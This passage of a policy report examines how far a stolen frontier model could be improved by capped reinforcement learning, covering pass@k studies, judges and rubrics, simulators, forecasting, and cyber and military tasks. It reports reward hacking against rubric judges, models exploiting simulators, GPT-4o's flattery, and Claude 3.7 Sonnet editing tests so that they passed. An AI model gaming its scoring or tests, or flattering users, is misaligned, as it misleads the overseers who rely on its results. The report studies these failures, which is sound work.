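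The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On the Minerva test, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Results on the programming and picture problems were much the same. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell.

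They also looked for evidence that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. The base model also assigned a quite high probability to the trained model's answers, though this check covered only two problems.

One possible explanation is that training reinforces the correct solutions the model happens to produce, which are mostly common ones, so its attempts become more alike and rare solutions disappear. Lost variety can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's, and it still fell behind the base model at large k.

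By contrast, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to imitate R1's worked solutions clearly beat its base model at every k, presumably because R1 supplied reasoning that the smaller model lacked.

### Lucky guesses

Guessing also raises scores when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts. A base model whose guesses vary widely could therefore look better than it is.

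Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The samples are small, especially for the AIME. But the pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test, so luck is unlikely to account for most of it.

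### New combinations of known skills

Base models have already trained on so many ordinary mathematics and programming problems that reinforcement learning on similar ones may add little. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeats, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on what each function does, then hid the definitions and applied reinforcement learning to problems that chain two functions. They tested the model on functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning.

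Reinforcement learning only on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs barely improved accuracy on the longer chains. With many attempts per problem (large k), the model trained by reinforcement learning also did much better on problems where the original had almost never succeeded.

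Practice on pairs must have taught the model something about chaining itself, because more reliable use of the single functions can't explain this result. Another copy of the model, which practised only single functions, reached about 90% on them. If chaining took no further skill, that copy should have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of chains of three. It solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains.

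A similar experiment at Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois gave a less encouraging result. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic with scrambled symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model to work forwards, backwards or either way, then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

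| Methods the model knew | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57% | 58% |
| Backwards only | 25% | 51% |
| Both | 47% | 96% |

The copy that knew both methods improved mostly by learning which one suits each problem. The backwards-only copy became nearly perfect at finding starting numbers but did not improve at the other kind of problem. None of the copies invented a method it had not seen.

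Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested chains of several problems. If the fine-tuning examples included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately. They acknowledge that this result conflicts with the string experiment.

The difficulty of the first training problems may explain the conflict. Yuan's model practised on pairs and must have solved them occasionally, because reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce. Krishnamurthy's model started with chains of three to five parts and may have failed nearly every time. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) fits this explanation. A model pre-trained only on single operations scored 0% on a combination of two, and reinforcement learning helped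 only once the pre-training data included a modest share of combinations.

The choice of training tasks matters too. In *OMEGA* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but did not reliably combine them. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), accuracy on unfamiliar chains of operations was 4.8% after fine-tuning alone, 14.8% with reinforcement learning on single operations, and 42.6% with reinforcement learning on whole chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on checkable multi-step tasks because, in its experiments, practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

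*Composition-RL* (2026) extends the idea to ordinary mathematics problems by joining two so that solving one requires the answer to the other. After practice on these pairs, a 4-billion-weight model scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after practice on the original problems. A 30-billion-weight model scored 78%, compared with 58%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models could already solve the chains occasionally.

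### Why the studies disagree

A controlled experiment at Carnegie Mellon University does much to reconcile these results. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They pre-trained the models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

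On problems of the lengths seen in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, close to what Yue and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the lengths seen in pre-training, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Training on problems that were far too hard did not work as well.

Reinforcement learning could also carry a skill into an unfamiliar setting, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools, but only if pre-training had included some simple examples from that setting. It was enough for these examples to make up 1% of the pre-training data, but not 0.1%. A state would therefore have to train the model on some material of its own first if the developer's data left out a secret field. This extra training might be a good use of compute anyway, since the Carnegie Mellon models did 10.8%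 better on the hardest problems when part of a fixed amount of compute went to further next-word training before the reinforcement learning.

These models had only 100 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Tests on larger models give some support to the idea that practice has to start near the edge of what the model can do. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on competition mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, but results varied widely. One Qwen model gained more than 24 points on the 2025 AIME, while a Llama model lost almost 17 points on the 2024 AIME.

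Cai and colleagues then instead used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of each model's ability, fine-tuned the model on about 20 worked solutions to problems near that limit, and applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models'. Counted across all five models, the base versions had failed 538 problems on all 256 attempts, and training made 226 of these solvable. But the trained models could no longer solve 38 problems that the base versions had solved, so the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350.

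Part of this gain may come from the test conditions. One base model was a reasoning model from DeepSeek, yet it scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. A score that low suggests that something, perhaps a limit on answer length, prevented the test from measuring the model's full ability.

Still, about 60 worked solutions are few enough for human experts to write, so a state with no stronger model to learn from could try the same approach. However, problems at the edge of a frontier model's ability would be hard for experts too.

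### Longer runs and larger models

Most of the studies on both sides used small models and fairly short runs. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but the trained model still fell behind its base model. They left open whether much more training would close the gap. ProRL (2025), a paper from Nvidia, argued that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat that result as a sign that new abilities may emerge from long training on hard problems, though none appeared in their own experiments.

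The most relevant large model is Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. Its average score and its best-of-K score (the best result among K attempts) both rose throughout reinforcement learning. Cursor concludes that the training did more than reweight solutions the model already had. The training tasks were real software work, the model never trained on the same task twice, and the later stages favoured harder tasks. These are good conditions for new abilities, according to the Carnegie Mellon results.

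This is a company's account of its own product, presented as curves without detailed figures. A rising best-of-K score also doesn't prove that the solutions are new, because a test with a limited number of attempts will usually miss very rare successes. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 256 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of containing a success. If training raises the rate to one in 20, nearly every batch will contain one. A model that picked tokens at random would eventually write any solution, so "able to solve" is only meaningful relative to a realistic number of attempts.

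### Reliability over many steps

On long tasks, a gain in reliability alone can look like a new ability. If a task has n steps that each succeed with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is q^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.0035% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 50-step task about once in 13 attempts and a 200-step task about once in 28,000. If training raises that to 99%, the model finishes the 200-step task about once in seven or eight attempts. It may not have learned any new step, but someone who tested both versions 256 times on the 200-step task would probably conclude that only the trained version can do it.

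Real tasks are usually more forgiving than this calculation, because a model can notice and correct its mistakes, although an early misunderstanding may spoil every later step. Still, the calculation shows why results on short mathematics problems may understate what reinforcement learning does for work that takes hours. Repeating such work thousands of times is rarely practical, and some tasks allow only one attempt.

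### Ceilings for a stolen model

If the original model's abilities limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, a state could get much of the same performance without any training. It could run the stolen model 100 times on each task and keep an answer that passes a check. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and attempts of 20,000 tokens, this takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP per task. A training run at the draft treaty's approval threshold uses 10^22 FLOP, which would be enough for about 12,500 such tasks, and none of that compute would count as training. Training would still reduce the compute needed for each answer, and it would help with tasks whose answers the state can't check afterwards.

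The ceiling may also be well above the original's everyday performance. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning methods, every trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A derivative could therefore beat the original in ordinary use without solving anything that the original never could. A finished frontier model probably has less room for this kind of improvement, because its developer has already applied reinforcement learning. If that training also removed rare solutions, an earlier checkpoint may still contain them.

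If further training can add abilities, each round lets the model occasionally solve some tasks it previously could not solve, and the next round can build on those successes. The post-training cap then matters more, because it limits the number of rounds. The cap covers roughly 6,000 tasks at 512 attempts each, which would allow three rounds of 2,000 if the state had enough tasks of the right difficulty for each round.

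The experiments with invented tasks give good reason to think that reinforcement learning can teach a model new combinations of skills it already has, but much less reason to expect new methods. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After reinforcement learning, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined features in unfamiliar ways, such as a rotating box that also moves, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost none of the problems that required discovering a different kind of motion. A stolen model could plausibly surpass the original at long, checkable tasks made of familiar steps, but these results do not suggest that a small training run would enable it to find methods that the original could never have found.

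## What happens when no exact check of the answer exists

No program can check an assessment of how a rival government would react to sanctions the way it can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Trainers have found substitutes for exact checks on such tasks, but these slow training and can teach the model to exploit the scoring instead of doing the task.

### What a usable score needs

Scores must be correct most of the time, or training will reinforce mistakes. They must be cheap and quick to produce, since a run may need millions of them and the chips can sit idle until they arrive. The scoring must be hard to cheat, because a model that makes millions of attempts is likely to find any weakness in it. And the trainer needs scores for many different tasks, or the model will learn the peculiarities of a few.

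Mathematics meets these conditions well. A program can compare the model's final number with the known answer almost instantly, the model can do little to cheat except guess, and public collections contain tens of thousands of problems. Programming meets the conditions nearly as well. Tests run quickly, but they cover only part of what a program should do, and a model that can reach the test files may change them. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that an outside evaluator caught Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet editing tests so that they passed, instead of fixing its code.

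A strategic assessment meets almost none of the conditions. Suppose a model writes 20 pages on whether a rival will blockade a port within five years. Nobody knows the answer during training. Experts could grade the reasoning, but they are slow and expensive, and they may disagree. Even the eventual outcome is weak evidence of one assessment's quality, because an analyst who gave a 20% chance was not necessarily wrong if the blockade happens. There are few comparable historical cases, and the model has probably read about most of them.

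### Judges, rubrics and preference models

The simplest substitute is a second language model that reads each answer and grades it, say from 1 to 10. A rubric makes the grading more specific. It is a checklist for one question, with a weight for each criterion:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

A rubric for the sanctions question might give 1.0 point for identifying the rival's alternative suppliers, 0.7 for estimating how long its reserves would last and 0.3 for citing past cases. An answer that covers the suppliers and the past cases but ignores the reserves scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65.

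In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several scoring methods by training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on about 3,500 medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged 16 answers to each question. The researchers then tested the trained models on 1,000 other questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
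|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge grades from 1 to 10 without guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the rubric methods shown here, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall grade instead of adding up the weights. Some of the improvement may come from adapting to the test, since HealthBench also grades with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. But in a related experiment, rubric training also raised scores on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% compared with unguided grading, which a judge's preferences can't explain.

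The best result depended on good reference answers. A thief who wants to improve on the strongest model available would need experts to write them and would lack a stronger judge, although Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped weak judges most. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining rubrics with exact checks worked better than using either alone.

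Trainers can also score answers without a rubric by using a preference model. People compare pairs of answers, the model learns to predict which one they will choose, and its prediction becomes the score. This takes a great many comparisons, and the model tends to favour superficial features such as length and formatting. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which training against such a model helped up to a point, after which quality fell, as measured by a better scoring model. Patel and AJ attribute the well-known flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to training on users' preferences. A model trained to advise on strategy could develop the same fault if the officials comparing its answers prefer reports that confirm their views.

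### The cost of a noisy judge

Suppose a judge approves good answers with probability t and bad ones with probability f, and its mistakes are random. Good answers then score t on average and bad ones score f, so training relies on a difference of t − f. With an exact check, the difference is 1.

Individual scores still vary by chance, and averaging over n rollouts reduces that variation only by a factor of √n. If the difference halves, the trainer needs four times as many rollouts to detect it equally well. In general, the number of rollouts needed grows by a factor of about 1/(t − f)². The last column of the table applies this to the 3.1 million rollouts that a model with 200 billion active parameters can make under the post-training cap.

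| t | f | Difference | Rollouts needed | Equivalent rollouts with an exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1× | 3.1 million |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.8× | 1.1 million |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.3× | 500,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25× | 124,000 |

These factors fit tasks that the model gets right about half the time. A fuller estimate is:

extra rollouts = q(1 − q) / [(t − f)² × p(1 − p)]

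Here p is the share of answers that are good and q the share the judge approves. If only 2% of answers are good, a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 approves 1.8 good answers and 29.4 bad ones out of every 100. About 94% of the approved answers are wrong, and the trainer needs roughly 30 times as many rollouts, rather than 2.8 times. Noise therefore increases the number of rollouts most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where new skills are most likely to appear.

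In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how such errors affect GRPO. The average advantage of good answers over bad ones is (t − f) divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Their analysis predicts that noise slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as t is larger than f. If the two are equal, learning stops, and if f is larger, the trained model gets worse. Their experiments on Python programming, with artificial errors in the scoring, showed the same change from improvement to decline. Under a compute cap, however, slower learning also means a worse final model, because the compute allowance runs out before learning finishes.

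A trainer can use some compute to get a more reliable verdict. A judge the same size as the model uses about 2N FLOP per token to read an answer, a quarter of the 8N needed to write the answer and train on it. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a majority vote of three verdicts raises t − f from 0.6 to about 0.76 and lowers the factor from 2.8 to 1.75. But this works only if the judge's mistakes are independent, and a judge that always mistakes a confident tone for good analysis will make the same mistake in all three verdicts.

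### Errors that a model can learn

Random errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts because they favour no particular kind of answer, but a systematic error consistently favours one kind, and training makes that kind more common.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on arithmetic and deliberately corrupted the scores. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in one format also did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid that format.

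Approving wrong answers was much worse. When the scoring program accepted answers that were merely close, the models learned to give close answers. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the scores no longer helped the models improve. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began to write Python-like code and make up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting answers for the word "Certainly" did less damage, since a correct answer can begin with it.

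The judge's error rate at the start did not predict the outcome. Accuracy could collapse even when the judge at first accepted very few wrong answers, so a trainer who tests a judge on ordinary answers may miss the error that later ruins the run.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting a weakness in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights during training on medical and science questions. Separate runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models not used in training graded the same answers for comparison.

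Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In the medical run with the weak judge, all three panel models rejected 39% of these new judgments at first and 65% by the end. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The larger models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, showed much the same pattern.

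The wrongly credited answers often met only half of a two-part criterion, did not state a required claim, or only mentioned the right topic. The panel rejected only 15–21% of the strong judge's new medical credits, and that share did not rise.

But a strong judge can't repair a rubric that leaves out something important. Judges with the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric for strategic assessments could easily have the same effect, because it is easier to check that a report mentions supply lines than to check that it is right about them.

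Several methods reduce the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random in each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to find out when the model starts to exploit them. They also explore an automated agent that looks for that moment in training logs.

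Researchers usually detect reward hacking by using a stronger judge, but a state training the strongest available model would not have one. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial workaround. They have the model answer with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answer without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a trainer could use it to decide when to stop, but not to detect that the rubric was wrong.

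### Simulators

A trainer can also let the model act in a simulated world and score the result. A chess simulation is exact because the rules define the whole game. For office software or online shops, trainers sometimes use another language model to simulate the environment. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a method in which the simulating model receives descriptions of the tools, the history so far and an example, then writes the reply that the real software might have given.

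*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained in such a simulation did better on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, than models trained in the real environment, and suggests that the simulated replies were more consistent. Another system, DreamGym, improved web-browsing agents without access to the real sites.

As the model tries actions that the simulator never learned about, the simulator's invented replies drift away from what would really happen. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents can then learn strategies that fail in reality. Patel and AJ give an older example in which a physics simulation was meant to teach a robot to walk, but the agent found a software error that let it move without taking steps.

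Engineers can compare a simulated office program with the real one and correct it, but they can't do that for a foreign government's decisions in a crisis. A war game consists largely of its designers' assumptions, and a model that trains on it for long enough may learn only how to win under those assumptions.

### Outcomes that become known later

Forecasting gives some political and economic questions a real check. The model receives a question and the information available at the time, then states a probability. Once the event has happened or failed to happen, a program calculates the Brier score:

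Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many questions, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities rather than exaggerating them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) scores forecasts against later events in this way, without human grading.

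*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on prediction-market questions. The model matched or surpassed OpenAI's o1 in accuracy, and its bets earned more than 10% in a trading simulation. Later systems also learn to search for evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast the same event on several dates, which lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores must use a version of the formula with a wider range, since always answering 50% would score 0.25 on the version above.

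*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion active parameters on just over 2,100 past questions. The model scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, compared with 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The difference could easily be chance, but scoring about the same as a frontier model at about 5% of the running cost is still impressive.

Single outcomes are a noisy measure of forecasting skill. If an event has a true chance of 70%, then three times out of ten a forecaster who says 50% will score better than one who says 70%. It takes about 80 such questions before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice the typical random error. If the questions are about past events, the model may already have read the answers.

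A freeze would make that risk easier to manage. A model stolen when the freeze begins has no training data about later events, so the supply of unseen questions grows every day. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,047 questions a day before filtering out poor ones. At that rate, collecting the 195,000 tasks that the post-training cap allows at 16 attempts each would take just over three months, or longer with filtering.

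Most of those questions would concern events that occur often and resolve quickly. Wars and blockades are rare, and questions about the next decade take a decade to score. Outcomes also can't show what would have happened under a different policy, which is what a government asking for strategic advice most needs to know. For political questions, forecasting is still the most promising of these substitutes, because forecasts are scored against what happens, which flattery and padding don't change.

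### Whether mathematics and code help elsewhere

A state could avoid these difficulties by training on mathematics and code in the hope that better reasoning carries over to other work. The most encouraging evidence is in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and found that it also improved at science, programming and planning. But copies fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same problems got much worse at following instructions.

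The Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics in 2026 gained less, and their Gemma model gained little even in mathematics. Each table entry gives the percentage score before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen, 2025 study | Qwen, 2026 study | Gemma, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
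| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The planning scores suggest that some of the apparent transfer is an effect of the test conditions. The two Qwen studies started from the same model, yet before any further training it scored 10.7% in one and 54.3% in the other. It then gained 55 points from the lower starting score but only 12 from the higher one. A base model can fail a test only because its answer isn't in the expected form, and reinforcement learning on mathematics may teach it to use that form.

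Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 2.87% on average in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19% elsewhere. In controlled runs on a model with 1.5 billion weights, training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither improved legal, financial or medical reasoning.

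Other studies disagree even about whether training in other fields helps with logic puzzles. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised the average puzzle score from 9% to 24% but made the model worse at programming. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training in other fields barely affected logic and puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) likewise found that logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly through training on those tasks. Mathematics, programming and science gained more from training in other fields, perhaps because pre-training had already covered them well.

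A program can mark the answers to most of these tests, including the legal and medical ones, because researchers need some way to measure progress. The tests are therefore only indirect evidence about open-ended advice. The models were also small, and larger ones may transfer more from mathematics and code. But a finished frontier model's weights probably already contain most of whatever carries over.

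## Cyber, military, strategic and biological tasks compared

Training a model on mathematics does not reliably improve its performance on other work, so a state that wants to improve a stolen model in a particular field generally needs a way to score the model's work in that field. Scoring is much easier in some fields than in others. A program can check within seconds whether a model has repaired a piece of software, but historians may still disagree decades later about whether a plan to deter a neighbour was sound.

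### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a machine can check most results. In the standard exercise, called capture the flag, a model has to find a short text hidden on a deliberately flawed practice system, and a program compares its answer with the real text. Repairs can be checked nearly as easily, by testing that the fault is gone and that the software still passes its ordinary tests.

A contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, shows how well this works for defence. The organisers planted 70 flaws in software, so they knew in advance what the automated systems should find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, the seven finalist teams found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43, at about $152 per fix. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws.

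Reinforcement learning works well when scores are reliable and easy to obtain, but frontier developers have had access to such scores too, so a stolen model would already be highly capable at cyber tasks. The best public measure of this capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. AISI builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and counts how often a model completes an attack on one without human help.

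In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the first success on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results from a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

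| Model | Range | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

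These tests were easier than real attacks in some ways. No human team was defending the network, and Mathur reports that a set-up error gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI also ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. A thief runs the weights on its own machines and can leave such safeguards out, so the results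 are a good guide to what a thief could do, though a poor guide to what ordinary customers can do.

Further training under a cap would probably add little to this, because a model that succeeds in every run of an exercise learns nothing from repeating it. The state would need harder exercises, and AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy.

Long exercises also use up the compute allowance quickly. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, a full-length attempt takes about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP by the 8N formula, so the post-training cap would cover about 625 attempts. It would cover about 2,200 at the lower compute per token measured for agents, which don't train on everything they read. At 16 attempts per exercise, the cap would allow roughly 40 to 140 exercises. If each attempt took 15 hours,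 100 training steps would take about two months, even with unlimited chips.

The most direct evidence supports the same conclusion, since OpenAI's specialised training of gpt-oss brought no clear improvement on professional-level cyber problems. One result hints that the same model can still improve a good deal. The May version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the April version had never finished it. But AISI does not say how much training separated the two versions, and Anthropic was not working under a cap.

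In cybersecurity, the theft itself therefore matters more than the training that follows. How much it matters depends on what the state could have downloaded legally. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In February 2026, it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. These figures imply that a stolen frontier model could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model could. The newest models were ahead of that trend, so the true advantage may be larger. One generation can also make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successors always did.

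A thief would also have more than one developer to steal from. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

### Military engineering and planning

Engineers can score many designs with a physics simulation, which might calculate how air flows around a wing or how a bridge bends under a column of trucks. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, 3.1 million attempts fit under the post-training cap. If one simulation takes an hour on one ordinary processor, 1,000 processors could score all of these attempts in about four months. The draft treaty doesn't count this computation, because the simulations don't train anything.

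Simulators can also score some kinds of planning. Given the stocks, roads and vehicles, a program can work out whether a supply plan delivers enough fuel on time. However, conventional optimisation software has solved such problems for decades. A language model mainly helps by turning an officer's untidy request into a problem the software can solve, and frontier models are probably good at that already.

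The score is only as accurate as the simulator, and a model trained on that score tends to learn to exploit the simulator's errors. If a simulated army's trucks break down less often than real ones, the model will learn to plan for too few spare parts, because those plans score best.

Skills learned in simulation can work in reality if engineers correct the simulator or the software. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich trained a small program to race drones, using measurements from real flights to adjust their simulator. The program then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

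DARPA's work on air combat went more slowly. In a 2020 contest, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, but the fight was simulated and the program had exact data on its opponent's position. Engineers later installed similar software in a modified F-16. According to DARPA, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

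Neither project trained a large language model, and the drone program was tiny compared with a frontier model. A state that wants a better autopilot has less reason to steal a model, because it can train a small specialised program from scratch, well below any proposed cap. Stolen weights would help more with work that mixes calculation and language, such as reading test reports, writing simulation code and suggesting design changes.

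Military work of this kind may offer a thief the largest gains from further training. Developers have probably done little reinforcement learning on a particular army's equipment, so even a small run could bring large gains. If a developer had used the equivalent of only 10^20 FLOP on such tasks, a thief who used the whole cap would gain about 45 points, according to Ord's slope. The army could also use its test records to correct its simulators. However, nobody outside the armed forces seems to have measured such a gain. The published Chinese projects mostly report speed and give little evidence that the resulting plans are good.

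### War games and opponents who adapt

Strategy is harder because there are few real examples to train on. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic catalogue, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, while the post-training cap would allow about 195,000 tasks at 16 attempts each. The 95 wars may not all be suitable training tasks, because their weapons ranged from muskets to cruise missiles and the model's training data almost certainly includes how they ended.

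War games can produce as many examples as a trainer wants, particularly if models play all the roles. But the trainer still has to decide how the opponent behaves, and a real opponent will change its behaviour once it notices a pattern.

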